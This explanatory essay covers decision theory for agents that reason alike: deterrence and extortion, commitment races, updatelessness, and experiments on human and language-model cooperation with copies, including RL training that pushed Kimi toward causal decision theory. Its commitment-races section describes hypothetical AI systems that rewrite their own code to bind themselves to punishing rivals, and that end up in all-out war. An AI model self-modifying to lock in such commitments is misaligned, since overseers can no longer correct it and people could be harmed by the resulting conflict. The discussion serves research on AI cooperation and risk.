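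Exact copies gain nothing by threatening to retaliate, because they would refrain from attacking anyway. The threat may even be harmful. If each copy launches its weapons whenever its warning system reports an attack, and each system gives a false alarm one year in a hundred, there is about a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that neither side wanted. Two powers that are certain they reason alike should therefore give up retaliation on warning, but if they only suspect it, they may want to keep some threat as insurance in case they are wrong and one strikes first.

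The victim of such a strike has no reason to retaliate based on its likeness to the attacker, because it already knows what the attacker has done. It would retaliate only if it followed an updateless policy, had committed to retaliating beforehand, or wanted revenge.

In this model, the two sides may not need to reason alike to keep the peace. If striking first did nothing to weaken the other side's retaliation, each side would prefer to refrain whatever the other did. Weapons that an enemy cannot find or destroy, such as those on well-hidden submarines, bring the game closer to this case, so peace depends less on trust and on any theory of how rivals reason.

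### Why should anyone give in to a threat?

A deterrent threat works only if the rival takes it into account. But the rival can be updateless too, and may consider a policy of ignoring threats. Suppose the rival gains 5 from an unpunished attack and loses 15 from a punished one, while the defender loses 10 if it doesn't retaliate and 12 if it does. If the rival will attack regardless, retaliating only increases the defender's loss. A defender that can predict the rival's policy will therefore drop the threat, and the rival can attack safely.

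The same reasoning protects the victims of extortion, such as the company facing a ransomware gang. Suppose an extortionist demands 4 and threatens to do 10 of harm, but would lose 2 by doing it. A victim who always pays loses 4 each time, while one who always refuses loses 10 only when the extortionist carries out the threat. Refusing is the better policy if extortionists do so less than 40 per cent of the time. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* applies this argument to a civilisation facing a hostile superintelligence. If the civilisation has already locked itself into refusing, the superintelligence gains nothing by threatening it.

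In the table, the threatener's payoff comes first.

| | Deterrence | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |
| The target ignores the threat and the threatener carries it out | −12, −15 | −2, −10 |
| The threatener makes no threat | −10, 5 | 0, 0 |

The order of the payoffs is the same in both columns. The threatener most wants the target to give in, and the target most wants to face no threat. Carrying out the threat is the worst result for both agents. An agent that looks only at this order therefore can't consistently resist extortion while respecting deterrence. An attacker with these payoffs should ignore deterrent threats if it expects fewer than a quarter of defenders to carry them out, which is the same kind of bet a victim of extortion makes.

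Deterrence and extortion can't be distinguished by whether carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would, and so would punishing a victim who refuses to pay. Gauthier uses this test to distinguish threats from other conditional statements. If Bob tells Ann that he won't help with her harvest unless she helps with his, he isn't threatening her, because he loses nothing by withholding his help. It also doesn't help to ask whether the threatener would have threatened someone who was sure to ignore it, since the answer is usually no in both cases.

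A more promising test compares the target's position with what it would have been if the threatener had left it alone. The victim of extortion is 4 worse off for having met the extortionist, while a deterred attacker loses only the chance to take something from the defender. This test agrees with most people's judgement in clear cases, but it requires a baseline, and the parties may disagree about it. In Gauthier's example of the lane, Bob is deterring a free rider if shared upkeep is the normal arrangement. If each farmer is normally responsible for the stretch he or she needs, Bob has to maintain his own stretch anyway, and Ann may feel that he is extorting free labour. Similarly, two governments that claim the same territory will each regard their own threats as deterrence.

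Gauthier suggested that fully rational people might not threaten one another, because the rational response may be a policy of resisting threats. But if such people ignored deterrent threats as well, they would need some other reason not to attack one another. Exact copies would have one because they reason alike, but rivals who are less alike and stand to gain by striking might not.

A proposal known as mutual assured AI malfunction also raises the question of whether a threat is deterrence or extortion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state that this threat keeps permanently in second place may see it as extortion. The threat can avoid the paradox of deterrence,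 because a state that fears its rival's superintelligence may gain by sabotaging the project even after the threat has failed. That makes the threat more credible than one of nuclear revenge, but the same incentive may lead a state to attack without being provoked. Critics doubt that states could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, agree on which steps would justify sabotage, or do lasting damage to a project spread over many sites. They also warn that an attack could start a wider war.

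### Racing to commit

If each side can gain by making the other take its threats and refusals as given, each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019) named this contest in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose acts purely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins.

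An agent moves second if it learns or works out what the other has committed to before making its own choice, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. Thinking hard about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, because it may discover a commitment that it would then have to yield to.

The earlier version of Chicken, in which a lone winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and each driver gets −10 if they crash, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a driver can commit to going straight before knowing what the other has done, and let c be the probability that the other commits. If only one commits, the other sees this and swerves, and if neither commits, both swerve. Committing is then worth 1 − 11c and waiting is worth −c, so committing is better if c is below 10 per cent. If each driver puts the probability at 5 per cent, committing looks worth 0.45 and waiting −0.05, so both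 commit and crash.

Exact copies would avoid this crash, because each would realise that if it commits, the other will too. For players who are merely similar, waiting is better if the match probability is above 1/6, the same threshold as for swerving in the ordinary game. This threshold is low, but it depends on how bad a crash is. If each driver lost only 2 in a crash, the threshold would be 1/2.

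Kokotajlo also describes two AI systems that try to avoid being exploited. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they fight an all-out war. The two solutions may differ very little, as they did in Treutlein's example.

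Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not prevent this, because the pressure to commit early comes before a system has had time to become wise enough to foresee the problem and choose a better commitment. In reply to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, he says that an AI could change its code to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and could more easily prove that it had done so. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to worry about their reputation. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought, though he does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

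### Does being updateless help?

When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself. He worries that becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, based on whatever one happens to believe at the time.

In the game of Chicken above, an updateless driver's choice depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. A driver with a prior of 5 per cent for c commits to going straight, while one with a prior of 20 per cent waits. If these two meet, the cautious driver yields. If two drivers with the 5 per cent prior meet, they crash, even if each sees the other's commitment in time to swerve. In that position, a causal reasoner that had not bound itself would swerve and lose only 1. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that is best by its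 prior, but the theory doesn't specify which prior to have.

Defenders of updateless reasoning reply that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, since it can follow a policy of, for example, swerving when it sees that a crash is coming. Such a policy makes the agent less reckless, but a rival that knows the agent will swerve has an incentive to commit first. DiGiovanni therefore thinks conditional policies can prevent commitments that overlook basic contingencies, but do not remove an agent's incentive to limit how much its choices depend on the other side's.

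A better policy might discourage bullies without always causing a crash. If a driver goes straight slightly more than one time in eleven against a rival who has committed to going straight, the rival expects to lose by committing. The driver loses about 1.82 on average each time it meets such a rival, whereas it would lose 1 by always yielding. If every rival would otherwise have committed, the policy is worthwhile as long as fewer than 55 per cent of them still do. This is the same calculation as for retaliation, with the same weaknesses. Rivals have to be able to foresee the response, and two drivers who each regard the other as the bully may both go straight.

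The difficulty of avoiding such conflicts may grow with the agents' abilities, although some people expect superintelligent agents to be good enough at solving problems to find a way out. A Go player who improves can beat more opponents, but will not find it any easier to beat an equally improved copy of itself. Similarly, more intelligent bargainers can devise better agreements, but also better ways to get a larger share. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to adopt bargaining procedures similar enough to prevent incompatible demands.

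As a compromise, an agent could update on the results of its own reasoning but not on what it observes. It would then never have a reason to stop thinking, and could still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. But a rival that updates on neither its reasoning nor its observations can commit before thinking and leave the more thoughtful agent to adapt. Agents that trust their priors may win many encounters and then lose everything in one, so it is unclear whether they would outlast agents that update and may lose a little in many encounters.

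### Commitments that allow second thoughts

Several proposed remedies give agents time to discover that their commitments clash. In one, agents register their commitments with a shared system that timestamps them. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it before then.

Suppose the period is one minute, and Alice commits to going straight one second before Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. Under the rules, the party that committed later may make its final decision depend on the other's, but the earlier party may not. Bob can therefore choose to withdraw if Alice does not. Both know that only he has this option, so he is the natural one to yield. The system keeps both decisions secret until the deadline, so neither can gain by declaring early that it will never back down.

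This would prevent some accidental crashes, but it still rewards whoever commits first, and Bob could refuse to withdraw, hoping to frighten Alice. The system also has to be the only convincing way to commit. If Alice can bind herself outside the system, the delay no longer protects Bob.

*Open-minded updatelessness* deals with agents that commit before they have thought of some important possibility. An open-minded agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of such a possibility and then reconsiders its plan using the new prior, so it can abandon a commitment that it made out of ignorance. Such revision does not help two agents that have thought of all the same possibilities but assign them different probabilities, as the drivers with different priors do. Rivals might also find an open-minded agent's commitments less convincing if they think they can talk it out of them by pointing out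 something new.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist outside influence by committing before it simulated anyone else. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The post now claims only that its proposal can prevent a disaster when the conflict between two sides' commitments is small. Renegotiation between programs that can read each other offers similar protection.

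All these remedies are easier to introduce before anyone knows who would win the race. An agent that expects to commit first has little reason to accept a delay, but agents that do not yet know whether they will be first can all expect to gain from one.

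## How people and language models play against someone like themselves

The arguments so far concern how players should choose against someone like themselves. Researchers have also put people and language models into one-shot games and counted how many cooperate. These experiments show how often players treat likeness as a reason to cooperate, but not whether they are right to do so.

### Twenty friends and one choice each

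In 1983 Hofstadter put the one-shot dilemma to twenty friends and acquaintances. Each sent him a single choice, and he played it against the choices of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 (6 × $5 plus 13 × $1) and each cooperator earned $15 (5 × $3). Each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected.

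A cooperator who had counted on the others to think the same way was badly wrong. Each cooperator's choice matched those of only five of the other nineteen players, or 26 per cent. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of a match is above 71 per cent. The result suggests that clever players who know that the others are clever still can't necessarily rely on one another to be superrational. It doesn't refute Hofstadter's argument, which concerns players who can.

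### Cooperating only while the other's choice is unknown

For *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had eighty Princeton students play a long series of games on a computer, with a different opponent each time. Six of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas, and each came up three times in disguise: once when the student didn't know the opponent's choice, once when the student knew the opponent had defected, and once when the student knew the opponent had cooperated.

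| What the student knew | Students cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% of the time |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% of the time |
| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 37% of the time |

In about a quarter of these sets of three, the student defected in both informed games and cooperated in the uninformed one. This conflicts with the dominance argument, which implies that someone who would defect whatever the opponent had done should also defect without knowing what it was. But an evidential reasoner would play this way against a similar opponent, because a student's choice is evidence about the opponent's only while the opponent's is unknown. The payoffs in a typical game were 85, 75, 30 and 25 points, so for such a reasoner, cooperating had the higher expected score if the probability that both players would choose alike was above only about 0.57.

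Kindness explains the pattern poorly. Students who wanted to be fair had the most reason to cooperate when they knew their opponent had cooperated, yet students cooperated less than half as often in that case as when they didn't know their opponent's choice.

Shafir and Tversky thought the explanation was flawed reasoning rather than evidential decision theory. In their view, people often fail to work through the consequences of each possibility until they know which one is real, and sometimes act as if they could influence an outcome while knowing that they can't. They called this quasi-magical thinking. In a follow-up, forty of the students faced a version of Newcomb's problem with $20 in one box and either $250 or nothing in the other. The predictor was a computer program that had been right about 85 per cent of the time. About 65 per cent of the students took only the uncertain box. Here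 too, an evidential reasoner and a quasi-magical thinker would choose the same way, so we can't tell from the choices alone which kind of reasoning produced them.

### Feeling similar

The psychologist Ilan Fischer based a theory on a player's own impression of how similar the other player is, which he called subjective expected relative similarity. A player estimates how likely the other is to make the same choice, and cooperates if that probability exceeds the game's break-even point. Fischer offered the theory both as advice and as a prediction of what people do. The two players' impressions may differ, and either may be inaccurate.

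In one experiment, Fischer led 215 undergraduates to see their opponent as either more or less like themselves, then had them play a dilemma with a break-even point of either 0.63 or 0.8.

| Break-even point | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **0.63** | 33% cooperated | 59% cooperated |
| **0.8** | 25% cooperated | 34% cooperated |

Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts. In another experiment, similarity instead made more difference in the game with the higher break-even point. Raising perceived similarity increased cooperation from 40 to 70 per cent in that game and from 67 to 80 per cent in the other.

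People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot dilemmas on average, according to meta-analyses cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). Fischer's students therefore ranged from well below the usual rate to well above it. But his results could also be explained by people being nicer to those who resemble them. Strangers who discover that they share a birthday become more willing to do each other favours, even though sharing a birthday is no evidence of how either will play a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the break-even point is lower, a player also gives up less by cooperating, relative to what mutual cooperation is worth. Kindness would therefore push cooperation in the same direction as Fischer's rule in both rows and both columns of the table.

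### Telling language models how similar they are

Language models are better subjects than people in some respects. An experimenter can ask the same model the same question many times, change one number in it, read the reasoning the model writes before answering, and truthfully tell the model that its opponent is a copy.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told each to maximise its own points. The prompt also said that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to the model's own, meaning that the two reason and reach conclusions alike to that degree, and that the other agent had been told this too. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The researchers collected ten answers at each value of X, so the result at any one value is rough.

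When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. The models behaved very differently from one another when the prompt included a similarity score.

| Model | As the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched abruptly from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change gradually |
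| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated more and more, up to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two acts at every score, with a slow rise in cooperation |

The six models that switched completely did so at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. In its written reasoning for a score of 40 per cent, Qwen calculated that if it cooperated, the other agent would copy it 40 per cent of the time and otherwise defect, for an expected 0.8 points. Defecting would earn 1 point either way, so Qwen defected. It noted that cooperating becomes the better choice above 50 per cent. This is the copying model from earlier, with a partner who defects when not copying. A few answers instead relied on the assumption that a partner who did not copy would do the opposite, which raises the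 threshold to 75 per cent.

If the models were calculating like this, payoffs that lower the tipping point should make them switch to cooperating at lower scores, and they did. When the researchers raised the benefit that each player's cooperation brings to the other, so that the tipping point fell to 20 or 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten, which leaves the tipping point unchanged, made little difference. Gemini also switched more sharply when the researchers let it reason for longer.

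Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the written reasoning into seventeen kinds of justification. Arguments from the player's own payoff were prominent throughout. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of answers, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. If the written reasoning reflects what drove the choices, there is less support here for the rival explanation of Fischer's results, that players are simply kinder to those like them.

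Six models followed the pattern and three broke it. One of the three, GPT-5.4 mini, reached the orthodox conclusion at a score of 100 per cent. It wrote that defecting dominates and that both players, reasoning the same way, would therefore defect. Another, Claude Haiku, argued both ways at 80 per cent. In one answer it compared 1.6 expected points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. In another it reasoned that two rational players with the same payoffs would both see that defecting dominates, and defected. At 100 per cent it followed the second argument every time, because more likeness made it surer that its opponent would defect too.

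The wording also affected the models' choices, though it would not have affected a purely calculating player's. When the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the numbers to keep the information the same, Claude Haiku never cooperated and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0 per cent.

Some of the results in other games are harder to explain as calculation. In a three-player public goods game, DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku never did, even though the tipping point is 50 per cent, as in the two-player dilemma. In Chicken, most of the models swerved about 90 per cent of the time when told nothing about similarity, which matches the mixed equilibrium. Once they had a score, they nearly always swerved, except that Gemma always went straight when the score was zero. It seems to have interpreted "0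 per cent similar" to mean that the other driver would do the opposite.

### Scores that mean nothing

A high score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested whether this affected the models' choices by telling them where the score came from. They named seven published tests, on subjects from expert knowledge and moral dilemmas to personality and everyday interests, and three sources of their own. One was the similarity game itself, which should be the most informative. The other two were sequences of die rolls and coin tosses unrelated to either player.

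The models hardly distinguished between kinds of similarity. Agreement about hobbies produced almost as much cooperation as agreement about Newcomb's problem, and Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated based on coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, but when a random score reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

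The models often did the arithmetic correctly, but they used a number without checking what it measured. People do something similar when they warm to a stranger who shares their birthday, though they are not computing a match probability.

The researchers then measured how similar five of the models actually were on four of the tests, and had the models play one another knowing the result. In one version, the similarity score was the rate at which two models gave the same answers. In the other, each model read its opponent's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself. An average payoff of 1 means that everyone defected, and 2 means that everyone cooperated.

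| Source of the score | Payoff with measured agreement | Payoff with the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

On the expert questions, the models' answers differed so much that the measured similarity scores led to almost no cooperation. The models still judged one another to be very similar, and cooperated. This earned high payoffs among these five models, but a model that reasons differently can easily exploit one that overestimates its similarity to unfamiliar models. One of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, defects at every similarity score.

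### The same model or the same reasoning?

A model may cooperate with a copy of itself because it is a copy, or because the copy will probably make the same choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested these explanations separately across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. They were therefore responding to the likelihood of matching choices rather than to the copy's identity, as evidential and functional decision theorists would want. The study also found that an identical instruction to be rational pushed different model families in opposite directions, which is less surprising given that decision theories differ on what rationality requires.

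Telling a model that it is playing with itself can still change how it plays in repeated games. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica told four models that they were playing a public goods game either with "another AI agent" or with themselves, and the label alone changed how much they contributed. However, repeated games give players other reasons to cooperate, and a model may expect a copy of itself to be a more reliable partner over many rounds.

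All these players relied on being told that their partner was like them. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* by Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), agents inferred the similarity from records of earlier play, and those that planned ahead settled into stable cooperation. The researchers explain this with the embedded agents described earlier, which treat their own deliberation as evidence about a similar partner. In some tests the agents saw their history with each other, so ordinary trust and reprisal could also explain the cooperation. In others they saw only how each had played against the same third parties. Cooperation in those tests is better evidence for the theory, because the two players had no shared history to reward or punish.

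### When copies must do different things

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, left out the scores and told thirteen models only that the other players were running the same model. The models played about 53,000 one-shot games without communicating. The researchers rated each outcome on a scale from −1 (the worst joint outcome) to 1 (the best), with 0 set at the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. They also rotated the names of the options so that a model that always picks the first option listed would not appear to be coordinating.

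In games where the players gain by matching, most of the models did better than the equilibrium. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the Stag Hunt and in public goods games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. In anti-coordination games, where the players gain only by choosing differently, several of the same models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Two copies that each reason their way to the option that looks best will both choose it. Larger models were not reliably better than small ones, and offering ten options instead of two made little difference.

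The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly avoided this trap. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods and battle of the sexes (in which both players want to match but prefer different options). Copies with nothing to tell them apart can do no better in anti-coordination than toss coins, which would score about 0, so these copies must have used some difference between them. The experiment labelled them Player 1 and Player 2, and those labels may have been enough, as numbers were for the copies in Wei Dai's game.

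The gains shrank when each side was a team of two or three agents, and nearly vanished when the agents had three options each. The best result was in games that pay both teams if each reaches its own target number of contributors. Because of the cost, Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the smaller models in teams, so it is unclear whether the stronger ones would have failed too.

The benchmark doesn't show how much of this behaviour comes from knowing that the other player is a copy, because it compares each model with an equilibrium rather than with the same model playing a stranger. Some models cooperate with nearly anyone. Affonso ran 25 models through mostly repeated games against a range of opponents and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Even in the tenth and last round, when nobody could punish a defection, Claude Opus 4.6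 cooperated 57 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether. Cooperation with a copy is therefore weak evidence that a model like Claude Opus 4.6 reasons from likeness, but it would be much stronger evidence for a model that defects against everyone else. Kundu and colleagues' design is more informative because it includes a baseline, in which the models defected.

### Training that favours causal reasoning

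Companies that train language models can change how the models play against copies of themselves, perhaps without meaning to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, from August 2026, shows how this might happen. The researchers took Kimi K2.6, one of the models that cooperated at high similarity scores, and trained it on 32 short scenarios. In one, two market stalls either hold or slash their prices, and in another, advisers to two rival ministries either reduce or expand their arsenals. In each prompt, the researchers told Kimi that the other player was the same model with the same weights, reading the same text.

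In the basic version, each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. In effect, each copy decides whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. The training repeated the following steps.

1. Kimi answers one scenario sixteen times. The weights and the prompt are the same each time, but chance affects the wording, so some answers may cooperate and others defect.
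2. Each answer gets a grade, which is the average number of points its choice would earn against the other fifteen.
3. The program subtracts the group's average grade from each answer's grade.
4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose twelve of the sixteen answers are "cooperate" and four are "defect". Each "cooperate" is matched against eleven other "cooperate" answers and four "defect" answers, and each "defect" against twelve "cooperate" answers and three other "defect" answers.

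| Answer | Average points | Compared with the group average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47 | −0.28 |
| Defect | (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60 | +0.85 |

Defectors outscore cooperators in every mixed group. If k of n answers cooperate, a defector's total exceeds a cooperator's by k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S), and none of these terms can be negative in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The training therefore strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection, unless all sixteen answers agree, in which case it changes nothing. With these payoffs, the group's average equals the share of answers that cooperate, so Kimi's copies earn less from one another as training goes on.

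Several readers thought that a method that lowers the model's own score must be faulty. Others replied that, like all standard reinforcement learning, it improves each answer against opponents held fixed. A causal reasoner compares acts in the same way. Bell and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that if a broad class of learning agents settle on any policy in such problems, it must be one that CDT would endorse. But the result depends on what the trainer rewards. If each copy received the pair's combined points, switching from defecting to cooperating would always add one point, and the same method would teach cooperation.

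In half of the scenarios, defecting alone earned 10 points instead of 2. Even a superrational model should not always cooperate in these scenarios. If two copies each cooperate independently with probability p, each earns 9p − 8p² points on average, which is highest when p is 9/16, or about 56 per cent. A superrational model would therefore defect some of the time, and training could reinforce those defections. In an appendix, the researchers suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers so that it can deliberately cooperate with the best probability.

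### From playing to professing

Rewarding Kimi for defecting made it defect more. At the first step of training, and still halfway through, Kimi reasoned about the market stalls and decided to hold the price. By the seventieth and last step, it went straight to the dominance argument and slashed the price. Training also changed Kimi's opinions. The researchers asked it a thousand times which decision theory it thought correct, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT.

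They also used a set of questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, now known as DTBench. One part has correct answers and tests whether a model can work out what each theory recommends. The other part has 130 questions about what the model itself would do or believe. Each answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Some of these questions never mention decision theory. For example, a question might be about whether it is worth voting when many like-minded people face the same choice.

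After training, 24 answers changed from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT and 2 changed the other way, a net shift of about a third of the answers that had favoured EDT. Only three of the 24 were about dilemmas between copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were Stag Hunts and three were abstract, so the change had spread well beyond the games Kimi trained on. Kimi's score on the questions with correct answers barely fell, which suggests it had not just become worse at reasoning.

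The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that any company trains a model on games so close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary training with several agents would push models towards CDT more weakly and with more noise, though there may be far more of that training. Other training might also easily undo the change.

So far the leading models have moved away from CDT. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic reported the same tendency in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the published account of how it tested the model. When the Kimi researchers put their open question to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a hundred times each, both models named functional decision theory every time. Someone who helped develop DTBench thought the trend suggested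 that companies are not yet doing much of the kind of training that favours CDT. Another commenter expected commercial pressure to work against CDT in future, because a company wants copies of its model to cooperate well with each other.

### Professing, playing and depending

A model's stated theory is poor evidence of how it will play. Before training, Kimi never agreed that it was irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, but afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. The trained model therefore gave contradictory answers depending on how the question was worded. A commenter on the experiment suspected that models name FDT because the people who ask about such an obscure subject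 usually favour that theory. Games played for points, even imaginary ones, are a better test than stated opinions, but Kundu and colleagues' results show that a change of wording can also reverse how models play.

How a model plays is also weak evidence of whether its choice and its copy's depend on each other. Claude Haiku cooperated 70 per cent of the time when told that it and the other player were 80 per cent alike. Two copies of it choosing independently at that rate would make the same choice only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). GPT-5.4 mini always defects, so it would match its copy every time but gain nothing from matching.

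Evidential decision theory (EDT) may recommend defecting even against an exact copy. Suppose a model knows that its copy will cooperate with the same probability as it will, but considers every value of that probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it finds itself cooperating, it should raise its estimate that the copy will cooperate from one half to two thirds, and if it finds itself defecting, it should lower that estimate to one third. Either way, the probability that their choices match is two thirds. With the basic payoffs in the Kimi experiment, cooperation requires a probability of three quarters, so EDT recommends defecting. If the model had studied its own record and knew exactly how likely it was to cooperate, it would learn nothing about the copy's choice from its own. EDT would recommend cooperating only if the model believed that it almost always cooperates or almost always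 defects, without knowing which.

A functional decision theorist would say that this asks the wrong question, because the model determines the probability itself and doesn't just observe one draw from it. With language models, an experimenter can either redraw one copy's answer, which leaves the other copy's answer as it was, or alter the weights both copies share, which changes how both play. Training changed the weights of every copy of Kimi at once, but it chose the direction of each change by comparing single answers with the others held fixed.
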